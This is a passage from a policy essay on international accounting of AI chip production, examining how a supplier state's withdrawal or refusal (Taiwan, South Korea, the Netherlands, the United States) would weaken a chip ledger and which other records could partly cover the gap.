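Supplier states have already used chip exports as a bargaining tool. In 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its office there, but reversed the decision within 48 hours. That November its foreign minister said such curbs were still "among the options under assessment" (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs*, 2025). During a trade truce with China, the United States suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year, ending November 9, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A host state could reasonably wonder whether suppliers would also use a chip count as a bargaining tool.

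If a supplier keeps selling chips but stops reporting them, the count quickly becomes inaccurate. At the 2026 rate of production, six months without reports from Taiwan would leave up to 16 million H100-equivalents not properly recorded in the ledger, about 14 times the number Epoch AI attributed to China at the end of 2025. A supplier that stops selling altogether doesn't harm the count, because there are no new chips to track.

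A six-month notice period like the one in the nuclear agreement would give the other parties time to check the register and prepare for the gap. The notice period would be more useful if the departing state also had to keep its old records and hand over a copy. That wouldn't stop a government determined to leave at once, but it would preserve the history of the chips already in use.

### If one state refuses from the start

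Skeptics can argue that production accounting depends on every supplier's cooperation, since one missing producer makes the total unknown. One refusal could also lead to others. South Korea might object to Samsung exposing its customers if TSMC doesn't, and China might use any gap as a reason to keep inspectors out of SMIC.

Most AI chips leave a trace at several chokepoints, so if inspectors lose one set of records, they can still estimate the total from the rest.

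| State that refuses | Main loss | What could cover part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Dies, finished chips and most server deliveries | HBM sales from South Korea and Micron; American designers' sales |
| South Korea | Most HBM | Packaging records in Taiwan, which show how many stacks went into each chip |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines sold to China | Records of American and Japanese toolmakers; satellite images of fabs |
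| United States | Designers' sales, Arizona's output and the present location of most chips | Taiwanese and Korean export records |

South Korea's refusal would be the easiest to work around. TSMC makes the bottom die of each HBM4 stack for SK Hynix, so TSMC's records would give a fairly accurate count of those stacks. Monitors would mainly lose track of memory sold to buyers who package it elsewhere, like the stacks Samsung sold to China in 2024. The Netherlands' refusal would matter mostly for China's fabs, where a list of machines gives only a loose upper limit on chip output even with Dutch cooperation.

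If Taiwan did not take part, inspectors would have to estimate chip production from shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If the HBM makers shipped 80 million stacks in a year, that would be enough for 10 million chips with eight stacks each or 16 million with five. The American designers could narrow the range by reporting how many of each model they had sold. Even then, the inspectors would miss chips without HBM, and they could not check the designers' figures against TSMC's. They might notice a large secret program this way, but they could not enforce a limit of a few thousand chips.

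No other state can make up for an American refusal. Taiwan and South Korea could report how many chips they had shipped to the United States, but not how many were still there. If 5 percent of the 38 million H100-equivalents had since left the country, that would be 1.9 million, just under the cap of 2 million used earlier as an example for China. American inspectors could search for the chips at home, but the other parties would have to trust Washington's report of what they found.
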